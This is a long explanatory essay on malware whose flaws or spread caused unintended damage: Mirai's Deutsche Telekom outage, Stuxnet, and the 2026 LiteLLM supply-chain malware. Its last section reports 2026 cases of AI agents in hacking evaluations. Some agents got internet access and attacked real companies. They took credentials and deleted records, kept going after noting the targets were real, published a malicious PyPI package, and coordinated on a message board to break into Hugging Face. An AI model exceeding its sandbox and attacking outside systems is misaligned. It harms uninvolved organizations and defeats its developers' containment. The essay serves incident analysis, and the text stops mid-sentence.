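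A new variant that appeared in late November of that year attacked a feature that internet providers use to manage customers' routers. According to Deutsche Telekom's *The "open interface" myth*, the company's server sent a short request to port 7547 on the router, which then opened an encrypted connection to the server. The request gave no access to the router's settings. But in early November somebody had publicly disclosed a flaw in another manufacturer's router, which would run commands that an attacker inserted into such a request. The variant sent these commands to routers all over the world.

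On the afternoon of Sunday, 27 November, Deutsche Telekom's customers began to lose their connections. Fortune's *Deutsche Telekom Says Outage May Be the Work of Hackers* (2016) reported that the problem affected as many as 900,000 of the company's 20 million fixed-line customers. The company later gave a figure of more than a million routers.

News reports often assumed that the worm had infected these routers. Walsh (2017), in *Briton sorry he hacked a million routers*, wrote that customers removed the malware by resetting them. Deutsche Telekom denied that there had been any malware to remove. The company had an interest in saying so, but independent tests support its claim. The security company Comsecuris examined one of the affected models and found that it did not have the flaw, according to SANS Internet Storm Center, a group that monitors attacks. Tripwire's *Peter Parker Just Hacked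 900,000 Routers* adds that, in the same tests, the router did not run Linux and lacked wget, a common program for downloading files. The worm's commands therefore could not have worked on it.

The routers failed because of the attempts to infect them. Deutsche Telekom's early statement, *Information on current problems*, reported crashes or restricted service. On some models, the part that passed on requests to look up internet names stopped working, so a customer with a working line could be unable to open a website or make a call over the internet. In an interview with Krebs on Security (2016), a security news site, Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Technology Institute blamed "the sheer number of incoming connections" for bringing down routers that were not vulnerable. His institute found that the worm took over vulnerable devices within five to ten minutes after they were plugged in.

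The number of connections may not have been very high by ordinary standards. When Tripwire's writer listened on the port on Monday morning, an attack arrived within 90 seconds. At Slammer's peak, Saltzer's home computer had received one of that worm's packets about every 80 seconds, a trivial amount of traffic. The comparison is rough. One observation on one network may not reflect what Deutsche Telekom's customers received, and each attack on the port had to open a connection, which uses more of a router's memory than a single packet does. But if the rates were at all similar, a sound router should have coped easily.

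*Mirai goes Deutsche Telekom*, a blog post from the Berlin business school ESMT, partly blamed the company, arguing that a router that collapses under such traffic must have other defects, even if it lacks the flaw the worm was looking for. The post also argued that a firewall should have restricted port 7547 to Deutsche Telekom's own addresses, since only the company's server needed to reach it.

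Deutsche Telekom filtered the traffic within its network, after which restarting a router usually solved the problem. It then distributed new software that made the most common models more robust. The company delivered it through the same management feature, over connections that the routers themselves had opened to a known server. This method was close to the one Bontchev had proposed and very different from Welchia's. A company spokeswoman said the update was ready within 12 hours.

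### Daniel Kaye's aim and his sentence

Police arrested Daniel Kaye, a 29-year-old British man, at Luton airport near London in February 2017. He pleaded guilty that July in Cologne's regional court. According to SecurityWeek's *Briton Pleads Guilty to Mirai Attacks in German Court*, he said that a telecommunications company in Liberia had paid him $10,000 to attack a competitor, and that Deutsche Telekom had not been his main target. He wanted the money because he was about to get married. Deutsche Telekom's *Judgment reached on the 2016 router attack* (2017) adds that the attack was meant to scare off the competitor's customers.

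Security Affairs' *Hacker BestBuy pleads guilty to hijacking more than 900k Deutsche Telekom routers* quotes a report that Kaye testified he had never intended the routers to stop working and had wanted to control them without anyone noticing. This is credible, even though a defendant has every reason to say it, because he needed working routers to send traffic to Liberia. His lawyer said that Kaye had downloaded the malware's source code and used it in an "amateurish" way.

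Security Affairs reports that in early December Kaye used another faulty version of Mirai, which caused the same problem on more than 100,000 routers in Britain. Inexperience explains this outage less well than the German one, which had been international news for days by then, so he must have known the risk. He may have tried to correct the code and failed, or he may have accepted the risk of another outage.

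On 28 July, the court convicted Kaye of attempted commercial computer sabotage, which carried up to ten years in prison, and gave him a suspended sentence of 20 months. Prosecutors had asked for two years, and SecurityWeek's *British Hacker Convicted in Germany of Major Cyber Attack* reported that they and the defense both wanted the sentence suspended. In Reuters' *British "Spiderman" sentenced in massive German router attack* (2017), a court spokesman said the judges considered it proven that Kaye had tried to connect routers around the world to a botnet and attack a Liberian company, for a promised fee of 10,000 euros a month. The spokesman's summary did not mention any intention to cut off Deutsche Telekom's customers. American prosecutors had not needed to prove such an intention in the Morris case either.

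Deutsche Telekom put its losses at two million euros, but PYMNTS's *British ‘Spiderman’ Hacker Receives Suspended Sentence In Germany* quotes the presiding judge as saying that nobody could state the damage exactly.

Kaye received a longer sentence, 32 months in prison, for attacks he had meant to carry out. A London court sentenced him in January 2019 for flooding the network of Lonestar MTN, a Liberian phone company. Bloomberg's *Hacker Gets 32 Months for Attacks on Liberian Phone Company* (2019) reported that the attacks overwhelmed the country's internet infrastructure. Prosecutors said that a rival, Cellcom, had hired him. A BBC report quoted by Security Affairs says that one Cellcom employee arranged the attacks, with no suggestion that the company knew.

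### How a crash changes an outbreak

Blaster's author and Kaye both wanted many hosts that would keep working and attack someone else. Every crash deprived them of a host, at least for a while, and caused the host's owner harm that their plans did not require. Welchia's author presumably wanted working machines too, since there is little point in patching a computer and then making its network unusable.

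A crash, however, does not necessarily stop a worm from spreading. Early in the Blaster outbreak, with a doubling time of nine minutes, the number of infected hosts grew at a rate of 0.69 / 9 = 0.077 per minute. To cancel that growth, owners would have had to clean or disconnect infected machines an average of 1 / 0.077, or about 13, minutes after infection. Restarting a machine was not enough, because the worm restarted with it. Few owners could have identified and fixed the problem that quickly. The crashes could shorten the outbreak by persuading people to install the patch, but only after most of the growth had taken place.

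The crashes at Deutsche Telekom brought a much quicker response than Blaster's did. Hundreds of thousands of customers lost service at about the same time, and the company could filter the traffic for all of them and update their routers remotely. With Blaster, each owner or organization had to act separately.

But the German outage did little to protect the routers that the worm could infect. DW reported that Thomas Tschersich, Deutsche Telekom's head of IT security, assumed the attack had succeeded somewhere in the world, and the company later estimated that the worm had infected several hundred thousand devices. Kaye could use those devices only if they kept working, so their owners had much less reason to look for a problem than the Germans whose routers had failed.

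## Stuxnet: a targeted weapon found far from its target

Blaster and Kaye's version of Mirai crashed machines they could not infect. Stuxnet infected about 100,000 computers in 2009 and 2010 and apparently left nearly all of them working, because its payload acted only on one kind of industrial installation. It was meant to damage centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Citing anonymous officials, Sanger (2012) reported in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* that the United States and Israel had developed the worm. The US government had never admitted using such a weapon.

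### What the payload did

A gas centrifuge separates uranium by spinning it as a gas in a fast rotor. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), an analysis by a specialist in industrial control systems, describes Iran's model as an obsolete design with fragile rotors. Iran ran 164 of these machines together in a group called a cascade, and a small industrial computer called a controller set the speed of the whole group.

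The 2009 and 2010 versions of Stuxnet took over this controller. The *Stuxnet Dossier*, a study of the code by the security company Symantec, found that the worm monitored the motors for about 13 days and then raised their frequency to 1,410 hertz (cycles per second) for 15 minutes. Nearly four weeks later, it spent 50 minutes lowering the frequency to 2 hertz and bringing it back up to 1,064. Multiplied by 60, these frequencies give 84,600, 120 and about 63,800 revolutions a minute, compared with a normal speed of 63,000. The operators' screens showed normal values throughout.

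Langner argues that Stuxnet's developers wanted the rotors to wear out early rather than break all at once. In the summer of 2010, Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in stock, so it could have replaced them after a single disaster. One of Sanger's sources said the unexplained failures were also meant to make Iranian engineers doubt their own competence.

Nobody outside Iran knows how well Stuxnet worked. Sanger's sources said that the last attacks temporarily disabled nearly 1,000 of 5,000 centrifuges. Langner cautions that there is no information on how many controllers the worm infected, and that the problems inspectors reported in 2009 could have had another cause.

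### Why the authors used a worm

No network connected the controllers at Natanz to the internet, a separation known as an air gap. Engineers programmed them from Windows computers, often laptops, and moved files between machines on USB drives. An intruder therefore needed somebody to carry the program inside. Sanger's sources said they relied on engineers and maintenance workers, "both spies and unwitting accomplices". Nobody could control the program once it was inside, so its creators built everything it needed for the sabotage into each copy.

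The oldest known version of Stuxnet hardly spread by itself. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, reports that this version was in circulation by November 2007 and spread only through project files for Step 7, the Siemens software that engineers used to program the controllers. Langner infers that the attackers later lost direct access to the people who had carried it into the target facility, and so needed a version that could spread by itself.

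The later versions copied themselves to USB drives, and from March 2010 a Windows flaw let them infect a computer as soon as somebody viewed the drive's contents. They spread across local networks through shared folders, two more Windows flaws, and a fixed password in a Siemens database program. When two copies were on the same network, the older one updated itself from the newer.

### The limits in the code

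Before altering a controller, Stuxnet checked for a particular Siemens model and communications module. It also counted the attached frequency converters, which set a motor's speed, and went ahead only if it found at least 33 from two manufacturers, one in Tehran and one in Finland. The altered controller then waited until it had detected enough evidence of motors running between 807 and 1,210 hertz. Water systems and gas pipelines also use frequency converters, but presumably few would have met all these conditions.

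The worm also had limits on its spread. It deleted its files from a USB drive once the drive had infected three computers, and each infected computer copied it to new drives for only 21 days. These limits restrict each copy, but the total can still grow. Suppose that every infected computer passes the worm to one drive, and that every drive infects three clean computers. The first computer leads to 3 others, those lead to 9, and after ten rounds the total is

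1 + 3 + 9 + … + 59,049 = 88,573

computers, without a single drive breaking the limit. If USB drives had been the only route, the outbreak would have died out only if fewer than one infected computer in three had passed the worm on to a drive. The real worm also spread over local networks, where the cap on drives made no difference.

Finally, Stuxnet's installer checked the computer's clock and quit if the date was later than 24 June 2012. An expiry date like this suits a program that has to cross an air gap because it works without a connection, whereas a stop command might never arrive. But it depends on accurate clocks, which Code Red's author could not count on either.

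Stuxnet's expiry date was too late to contain the outbreak, since the most widespread version dated from March 2010. An expiry date in early May 2010 would probably have prevented most of the infections. But the worm first had to reach Natanz on a laptop or drive, then wait at least 13 days before it attacked. A date early enough to protect everyone else might have stopped the worm before it reached the plant.

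### Who had the worm, and who had it first

Symantec began monitoring traffic to the worm's two control servers on 20 July 2010. By 29 September it had counted about 100,000 infected hosts, roughly 60 percent of them in Iran. The hosts used more than 40,000 internet addresses in over 155 countries.

The count covers only machines that could reach the servers, so it omits air-gapped ones. It also shows no new infections in Iran from 22 August onward, probably because Iran had blocked connections to the servers. Both the total and Iran's share are therefore likely to be too low.

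Each copy of Stuxnet carried a log of the name, network and infection time of every computer along its path. Symantec used the logs from 3,280 samples to trace about 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones at five organizations, all with a presence in Iran. The Langner Group's *Matching Langner's Stuxnet Analysis and Symantec's Dossier Update* (2011) describes this finding as plausible but unverifiable without the data.

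Kaspersky's *Stuxnet* (2014) later identified the five organizations, based on more than 2,000 samples collected by the rival security company. Four were firms that worked in industrial automation: Foolad Technic, Behpajooh, Neda and Control-Gostar Jahed. The fifth was probably Kala Electric, which had developed and tested Iran's centrifuges.

One infection led to most of the others. The March 2010 version entered Behpajooh on 23 March, and a month later it reached a network that Kaspersky believes belonged to Mobarakeh Steel, Iran's largest steelmaker. It spread to thousands of computers within two or three months, and by July the infection had reached companies in Russia and Belarus. The April version, which was almost identical, entered Behpajooh in May but hardly spread. The difference was probably due more to which networks the worm happened to reach than to any change in its code, although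 Symantec warns that the samples may not be representative.

### Did a programming error let it out?

Sanger's article gives the best-known explanation. It reports that in the summer of 2010, CIA director Leon Panetta and two other officials told President Obama that the worm had broken out of Natanz because of "an error in the code". The worm had supposedly spread to an engineer's computer while the computer was connected to the centrifuges. When he later connected it to the internet, the worm did not detect that it had left the plant and began copying itself around the world. One official suspected that the Israelis had modified the code, but Sanger wrote that it was unclear who had introduced the error. In an interview for WGBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012), he said that the worm "had started in Natanz and escaped".

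Langner writes that the story of an infected controller passing Stuxnet to a laptop "cannot be true", because the controller held only the payload, without the code for spreading. The worm spread only between computers that shared a network or exchanged files, whereas Code Red and Slammer had tried random internet addresses. Langner thinks that contractors working at Natanz took infected laptops to their other clients, and that private connections between companies carried the worm abroad.

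This rules out the route the officials described, but the worm could have left the plant another way. An engineer's laptop could have picked it up from another Windows computer at Natanz or from a USB drive.

The logs are stronger evidence about where the outbreak began. Every infection that Symantec traced started at the five organizations, which contradicts Sanger's statement that the worm started in Natanz. Journalist Kim Zetter also concluded in her 2014 book *Countdown to Zero Day* that the worm first infected Iranian companies outside the plant, according to Goodin's summary in Ars Technica.

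In *Another Stuxnet Post*, Schneier (2012) quotes a further objection that the last revision dated from March and that the discovery in June had nothing to do with how widely the worm had spread. The argument about dates is weak, because Symantec found a version from April that was still infecting its first targets in mid-May, which is reasonably close to the sequence in Sanger's account.

Unlike the outside analysts, officials involved in the program could know what its authors had wanted. The limits on the worm's spread by USB drive also support their claim that the authors did not want it to spread without restriction. Even Kaspersky, whose evidence places the first infections outside Natanz, blamed the wider spread on "certain errors or design flaws". But the officials were explaining an embarrassing failure to the president, and some had an interest in blaming their partner.

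Analysts of the code disagree about whether the attackers intended the extra infections. Symantec called them "unintentional side-effects" of the way the worm spread, but also suggested that the attackers might have considered them necessary to reach the target. Langner thinks the attackers expected and accepted them, because the worm reported the names and addresses of infected computers to its servers. That evidence is ambiguous, since the attackers would also have wanted such reports to learn whether the worm had reached its target.

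The recovered versions suggest that the spreading code mostly worked as written. The conditions for spreading that Symantec describes concern dates, software and disk space, not whether a computer belonged to the plant. If the authors wanted the worm to stay at Natanz, they may have overlooked the need for such a check or wrongly expected the cap on USB drives to be enough. They may also have foreseen the spread and decided it was worth the risk.

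It is unknown whether any branch of the outbreak passed through Natanz. A copy that entered with a contractor and left on an engineer's laptop would still have a log that began at the contractor's company. The 12,000 traced infections are also only about an eighth of the hosts Symantec counted. Researchers also found a component, signed with a second stolen certificate, that probably belonged to another version nobody has recovered, and an error in that version could have gone unnoticed.

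### Wide spread, little damage

Stuxnet spread far beyond the machines its authors wanted to sabotage, whether or not they expected it to. But Kaspersky's *Stuxnet Victims Zero* describes this spread as "without any visible damage to home and corporate PCs". The sabotage code had nothing to act on unless a suitable controller was attached to the computer.

The target check only partly explains this. Slammer had no payload, yet its scanning alone caused serious disruption. Stuxnet avoided that kind of harm because it spread through drives and local networks, without flooding the internet. A target check can prevent unintended damage from a payload, but damage from spreading depends on how the worm finds its hosts and how much traffic it sends.

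Owners of infected computers still had to remove a program that hid its files and ran with full control of the machine. Until security companies and others cut off the control servers, Stuxnet's authors could also have sent any other program to a connected computer. Symantec saw no sign that they did, but only their restraint protected the owners.

### What the authors lost

Stuxnet's authors lost their secrecy because the worm spread. In June 2010, VirusBlokAda, a small antivirus company in Belarus, found it while investigating computers in Iran that kept crashing and restarting, according to *An Unprecedented Look at Stuxnet, the World's First Digital Weapon* (Zetter, 2014). This sequence suggests that Stuxnet caused the crashes. If it did, a fault on a few machines exposed the whole operation, whether or not a fault had also let the worm escape.

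Every additional host increases the risk of such a discovery. Suppose one infected computer in 10,000 ends up with a specialist who recognizes the worm. With 100 infected hosts, the chance of discovery is about 1 percent. With 10,000, it is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or 63 percent, and with 100,000, discovery is practically certain.

The worm was also more conspicuous than its predecessor because it used stolen certificates and previously unknown Windows exploits. Someone had submitted a sample of the earlier version to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, in 2007, but no antivirus company understood it at the time. Langner speculates that the worm's authors no longer cared much about detection and may even have seen some benefit in showing what such a weapon could do. But the sabotage depended on Iran's engineers blaming their own equipment, so discovery still harmed the operation.

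Within three months of the worm's discovery, the company that had issued the stolen certificates revoked them, Microsoft patched the flaws the worm used to spread, and Symantec publicly described how the worm altered controllers. Engineers at Natanz could now check a computer for the worm by searching for a single file name.

At the White House meeting, Obama asked whether to "shut this thing down" and decided to continue. According to Langner, the worm's developers could not have called off the attack anyway, because the worm had no instruction for removing its code from infected controllers. In August, Iran blocked the control servers, and the developers could no longer monitor or change the worm.

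## The LiteLLM malware of March 2026: a defect that exposed the attack

In March 2026, a crash exposed malware hidden in LiteLLM within about an hour, much as a few crashing computers in Iran had exposed Stuxnet. LiteLLM is a Python library that lets programs use AI models from many companies through one interface. The malware stole passwords and access keys, and tried to spread through clusters of servers. It also kept starting new copies of itself on the same machine, which froze the laptop of an engineer, who then went looking for the cause.

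### How the malware got into LiteLLM

Programmers get LiteLLM from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public collection of Python software. Installation tools often download it automatically because another program depends on it. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives a normal rate of 15 to 20 million installations a week and estimates that 40 to 50 percent of them take whatever version is newest. An attacker who can publish a new version therefore reaches many machines without scanning for them.

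The attackers, a group known as TeamPCP, got into LiteLLM through Trivy, a tool that checks software for security flaws. According to HackerNoon (2026), they altered Trivy on 19 March. LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy as part of their release process and had not specified which version to use. The altered tool stole the developers' PyPI publishing token, a kind of password. On 24 March, TeamPCP used it to publish LiteLLM 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later.

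Callum McMahon, an engineer at FutureSearch, described the second version in the company's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). This version collected login keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, encrypted them, and sent them to a server whose address resembled LiteLLM's. It also looked for access to Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a cluster of servers. If it found access, it read the cluster's stored secrets and tried to install a backdoor on every server.

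The malware is a borderline case of a worm because it could move through a cluster without human help but left only the backdoor on the other servers, not a full copy of itself.

The attackers clearly wanted the malware to go unnoticed. The backdoor posed as a "System Telemetry Service", according to the official advisory that Schaumann (2026) passed on to a security mailing list in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*. When a discussion of the attack began on LiteLLM's GitHub page, hundreds of automated accounts flooded it with spam, and somebody using the owner's account closed it.

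### Why the copies multiplied

Python can run an instruction from certain files every time it starts, before it runs the user's program. The attackers added such a file to version 1.82.8. Its instruction started a second Python process in the background to run the malware. That process also ran the instruction when it started, so it launched another process, which did the same.

FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) indicates that each copy, besides starting one other, launched a separate Python process to collect the credentials. That process triggered the startup file too, so each copy led to two more. The number of new copies doubled each round, from 2 in the first to 1,024 in the tenth. If each copy had started only one other, the total would have risen by one at a time.

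Suppose each copy takes 10 megabytes of memory. Counting only the newest copies, the malware then needs:

| Round | New copies | Memory for the new copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20 MB |
| 5 | 32 | 320 MB |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 GB |
| 12 | 4,096 | 41 GB |
| 13 | 8,192 | 82 GB |

A machine with 48 gigabytes of memory runs out by the thirteenth round, and doubling the memory allows only one more. McMahon's laptop had 48 gigabytes and was running about 11,000 processes when he gave up on it, an average of 4.4 megabytes per process. Twelve or thirteen rounds would produce roughly that many processes.

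The Morris worm also overloaded its hosts with copies, but those came from other machines, and its reinfection check stopped some of them. The LiteLLM malware apparently had no effective check, and it could fill an infected machine with copies without any outside contact. Even a check as weak as the Morris worm's would have stopped the growth. If the startup file had looked for an existing copy and ignored the result one time in seven, each copy's two chances to multiply would have produced an average of only 2/7 of a new copy, and the number of copies would have shrunk.

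An even simpler remedy would have been to start the second process with the option that makes Python ignore startup files. McMahon, posting as Fibonar on the forum Hacker News, wrote that the attackers had left out this single option. He found it strange that such a small omission had exposed a "pretty sophisticated payload".

The code worked as written, but its authors misjudged what it would do, apparently forgetting that their own program would trigger the startup file. Unlike Slammer's missing rate limit, this mistake would probably have shown up in a single test on one ordinary computer.

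The attackers also introduced the defect while trying to reach more victims. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* explains that the malware in version 1.82.7 ran only if a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy, the part that passes requests to AI models. Version 1.82.8 added a file that ran the malware as soon as Python started on any machine with that version installed, and the same file caused the crashes.

### How the crash led to discovery

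McMahon's code editor, Cursor, automatically started an old FutureSearch tool that depended on LiteLLM, and the installer fetched version 1.82.8 at 10:58, six minutes after its release. In FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor*, he writes that his laptop stuttered and then became almost unusable. He photographed the list of running processes and forced the machine to restart at 11:09.

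He then asked Claude Code, an AI programming assistant, to investigate. It replied that the strange commands were "not malware" and attributed them to a runaway loop in Claude Code, which used similar commands. MIT's Media Lab had made much the same mistake with the Morris worm in 1988. McMahon was not convinced and kept asking. At 11:40 the assistant found the malicious file, and at 11:58 it downloaded a fresh copy of LiteLLM into an isolated environment to confirm that PyPI was still distributing the file. McMahon emailed PyPI and LiteLLM's developers, and published a warning a few minutes later.

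Another user, who discovered the malware at about the same time, replied to McMahon on Hacker News that he had found it in much the same way. He also thought it might have stayed hidden longer without the runaway copies.

McMahon had raised his laptop's limit on running processes to about 16,000 for machine-learning work. Claude Code suggested a limit of 2,048 to prevent another crash. At 10 megabytes each, 2,048 processes would take about 20 gigabytes, less than half of the laptop's memory. The lower limit might have kept the laptop usable and given McMahon less reason to investigate.

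The overload may have protected him from the backdoor. The malware created the backdoor's file at 11:07, but the file was still empty when he restarted the laptop two minutes later. Writing a small file normally takes a fraction of a second, so the shortage of memory and processor time had probably delayed it. The malware may still have stolen his credentials, since it had several minutes to collect and send them before the restart. FutureSearch reported minimal damage and no leak of user data.

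### How long the packages were available

Many accounts say the malicious versions were available for about 45 minutes. HackerNoon gives 10:39 to around 11:25, and LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says about 40 minutes. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes.

These times are almost certainly wrong, because FutureSearch's test downloaded the malware from PyPI at 11:58. According to PyPI, the first report came 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and the quarantine that blocked further downloads came 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload. Counting from 10:39, that puts the first report at 11:58, when McMahon was contacting PyPI, and the quarantine at about 13:11. NHS Digital (2026) gives a later time for the quarantine, 13:38. PyPI's figures are the best available, because it ran the service and imposed the quarantine.

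PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads during the attack. The number of infected machines may have been lower, because automated build systems may download the same package many times and version 1.82.7 did nothing on machines that never loaded the proxy. Anyone using LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made installation, was safe because the image specified exact versions of the software it needed.

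FutureSearch also examined 2,337 PyPI packages that depended directly on LiteLLM and found that 2,054 (88 percent) would have accepted one of the malicious versions. PyPI now recommends that users wait a few days before installing new releases, so that researchers have time to find malware. Waiting would have protected users from both malicious LiteLLM versions, but it can also delay an urgent security fix.

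### What the attackers took

The malware stole credentials in far less time than it took people to discover it. In August, the security company Hudson Rock analyzed a stolen 153-gigabyte archive. The company's *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) counts 433,909 files and links 118,829 records from automated build systems to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco and Siemens. Many other files contained working passwords but nothing that identified their owners.

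The archive has more than three files for every download PyPI recorded. The defect could explain part of this, because every copy that ran far enough could have sent its own set of stolen data. But some files may have come from the attack on Trivy, which also stole credentials from build systems. Hudson Rock's follow-up, *From CI Pipeline to Ransomware & Breaches*, treats the two attacks as one campaign. The 2,488 domains are therefore weak evidence of how many organizations the LiteLLM malware reached by itself.

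TechRadar's *Massive supply chain attack sees terabytes of data belonging to some of the world's biggest organizations leaked online* reports that 434,000 build pipelines were compromised. That figure is so close to Hudson Rock's file count that somebody probably mistook files for pipelines. TechRadar also reports that the researcher Kevin Beaumont tested some of the stolen keys nearly five months after the attack and found them still valid. One affected organization had insisted that it had replaced them. Removing the packages from PyPI did not invalidate credentials the attackers already had.

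### How long it might have stayed hidden

AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argued that without the mistake the malware could have gone "undetected for many days or weeks", according to DEV Community. PyPI recorded an average of about 780 downloads a minute, and at that rate one more day would have added 1.1 million.

Version 1.82.7 gives his argument some support. It had no startup file, so it did not multiply in the same way. FutureSearch added it to its warning only at 12:30, almost two hours after its release, when people were already investigating the other version. But fewer machines would have run it, which would also have made it less likely to be noticed.

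Other evidence suggests that discovery might have taken hours without the crash. On 27 March, the same group published malicious versions of telnyx, another Python package. PyPI received the first report after 1 hour and 45 minutes, only 26 minutes longer than for LiteLLM. PyPI credits trusted reporters, whose warnings triggered an automatic quarantine, and does not mention a crash. The comparison is imperfect because researchers were already alert after LiteLLM.

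A separate compromise of LiteLLM on 21 October 2026 also suggests that such malware can be found quickly without a crash. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* reports that attackers used three engineers' GitHub accounts to publish version 1.107.0. Its malware also ran whenever Python started, but the article mentions no crashes. PyPI distributed it for 1 hour and 44 minutes. However, LiteLLM had become an obvious package to watch since March. *Contained*, LiteLLM's statement on the October attack (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026), says that all previous versions are safe.

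The crash therefore probably shortened the March attack, but there is little basis for saying whether by hours or weeks. Even a few hours would have mattered, because in October the attackers began testing stolen cloud credentials about four and a half hours after taking them.

### Did an AI tool write the faulty code?

Karpathy assumed that the attackers had "vibe coded" the malware, meaning that they had let an AI tool write it and barely checked the result. McMahon also called the mistake "likely vibe-coded". Neither gave evidence from the code. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* (2026) blames a "sloppy hacker" for the same defect.

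The idea is plausible because an AI tool could have produced working encryption and cluster-spreading code without anyone considering how the startup file would affect the rest of the program. But programmers were releasing worms with serious bugs long before AI could write code, and a person who added the file in a hurry could have made the same mistake. The thirteen minutes between the two releases are consistent with haste.

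The defect is weak evidence that an AI tool wrote the malware. Suppose that half of all attackers use AI tools, and that AI-written malware contains this kind of mistake twice as often as other malware. Finding the mistake then raises the probability that an AI tool wrote the code from 50 to 67 percent. Both assumed figures are invented, and if the mistake is equally common in both kinds of malware, the probability does not change. Drafts or chat records from the attackers would be much better evidence.

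TrendAI's *Do Security Blogs Enable Vibe-Coded Cybercrime* finds that AI tools have made it easier to turn published security reports into malware, but that someone with technical expertise still has to finish the code. An attacker without that expertise could easily release malware with a fault like the one in the LiteLLM attack. Such faults are therefore likely in general, but the finding does not show who or what wrote this one.

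### Shai-Hulud and worms that publish themselves

People used a stolen token to publish the LiteLLM malware, a step that TeamPCP had automated elsewhere days before. *Self-propagating malware poisons open source software and wipes Iran-based machines* (2026) describes a worm that searched each infected machine for tokens to npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages, and then published an infected version of every package those tokens controlled. The security company Aikido saw it target 28 packages in less than a minute. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) lists an npm worm called CanisterWorm, apparently the same one, as a stage in the campaign, after Trivy and before LiteLLM.

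A crash like the one on McMahon's laptop would do much less to stop such a worm. He restarted his machine about ten minutes after the infection, and by then the npm worm could have published dozens of infected packages. Each package could infect other developers' machines even if the first machine never started again.

OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source* reports that TeamPCP also released the source code of Shai-Hulud, malware that spreads through software packages. Other attackers had already begun to modify it. On 11 May 2026, researchers discovered an attack they named Mini Shai-Hulud. It involved malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

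An error that limits malware is easier to remove when the code has been published. The error in the LiteLLM malware would be as easy to correct as Code Red's seed. The correction is a single option, which McMahon named publicly two days after the attack.

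## AI agents that reached real systems by mistake in 2026

In several incidents in 2026, companies and a government institute were testing AI agents, which are AI models that take actions through software tools over many steps, and some of the agents attacked real organizations. The tests were most often meant to see how well the agents could hack. Nobody in charge wanted the agents to attack real organizations, whereas the people who hid malware in LiteLLM meant to break into other people's computers. In one incident a malicious package ran on 15 outside computers, and in another about 700 agents took part in a break-in at a single company.

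AI developers test a model's hacking ability before release to find out how it could help a criminal. A common format is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the agent must break into a practice machine and retrieve secret data, called the flag. Testers often switch off the filters that block hacking in the public product so they can measure the model's full ability. The test's isolation and the agent's behavior are then the main protection for outsiders.

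### Anthropic's tests

On 23 July, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began searching its test records because its competitor OpenAI had just disclosed a break-in by OpenAI's own agents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs. Claude got into real systems in six of them, all of which used exercises from Irregular, an Israeli security company. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, and set no limit on where it could look for the flag. Claude did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

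In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its practice target, a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. The model attacked the real company instead, took credentials, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. According to Anthropic's later assessment, from September, the model also deleted records. The model wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but continued as if it were part of the exercise.

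In another run, an unreleased research model could not reach its target either. It scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. An average Slammer host would have tried that many addresses in just over two seconds, but Slammer had only one exploit, while an agent can examine what it finds and choose a suitable attack. This agent stopped when it concluded that the system was real. That may have been luck, since the model usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the run.

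In August, Anthropic found another incident in records that its first search had missed. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. A wider search of about 481 million records turned up nothing else as serious.

These agents did not overload any systems, and nobody noticed them at the time. The January incident went undiscovered for about seven months. When Anthropic published its first account, it had made contact with two of the three organizations involved, and neither had detected the intrusion. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs. According to a machine-written summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), the company also paused some AI training and reorganized.

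### A malicious package on 15 computers

The remaining run, by Claude Mythos 5, most resembles a worm. The model found a document in the test materials with instructions for a fictional company's staff to install a Python package that did not exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public collection that also distributes LiteLLM, and wait for the practice target to install it.

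The model spent most of the run opening an account. It tried many email providers, looked for a phone number to register with, and tried and failed to get money to pay for one. It published the package after about 1,400 of its 1,881 actions.

The package was available for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and 15 real computers installed and ran it in that time. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that install new packages to check for malware. One of the computers leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into that company's database. The model was preparing another package when the session ran out of time.

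LiteLLM's malicious versions had more than 119,000 downloads, but hardly anybody had a reason to install the package that Mythos 5 published. It was like a worm with almost no vulnerable machines to infect. The damage stayed small because of the name the model happened to use and because PyPI responded quickly, not because of any limit in the agent or its instructions.

Like a worm, the package ran without a person's help on machines that nobody had targeted. It did not copy itself, unlike the npm worm that spread in March. An outbreak sustains itself only if each infected host leads, on average, to at least one more. Here 15 hosts led to one further intrusion, or 0.07 per host, and the agent itself carried out that intrusion from its original session.

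### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents did far more damage during ExploitGym, a test the company ran to measure how well several models could turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone, without internet access. But from 8 July, agents exchanged messages on an improvised message board, reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets.

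OpenAI had several chances to intervene. Its technical report and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) give this sequence:

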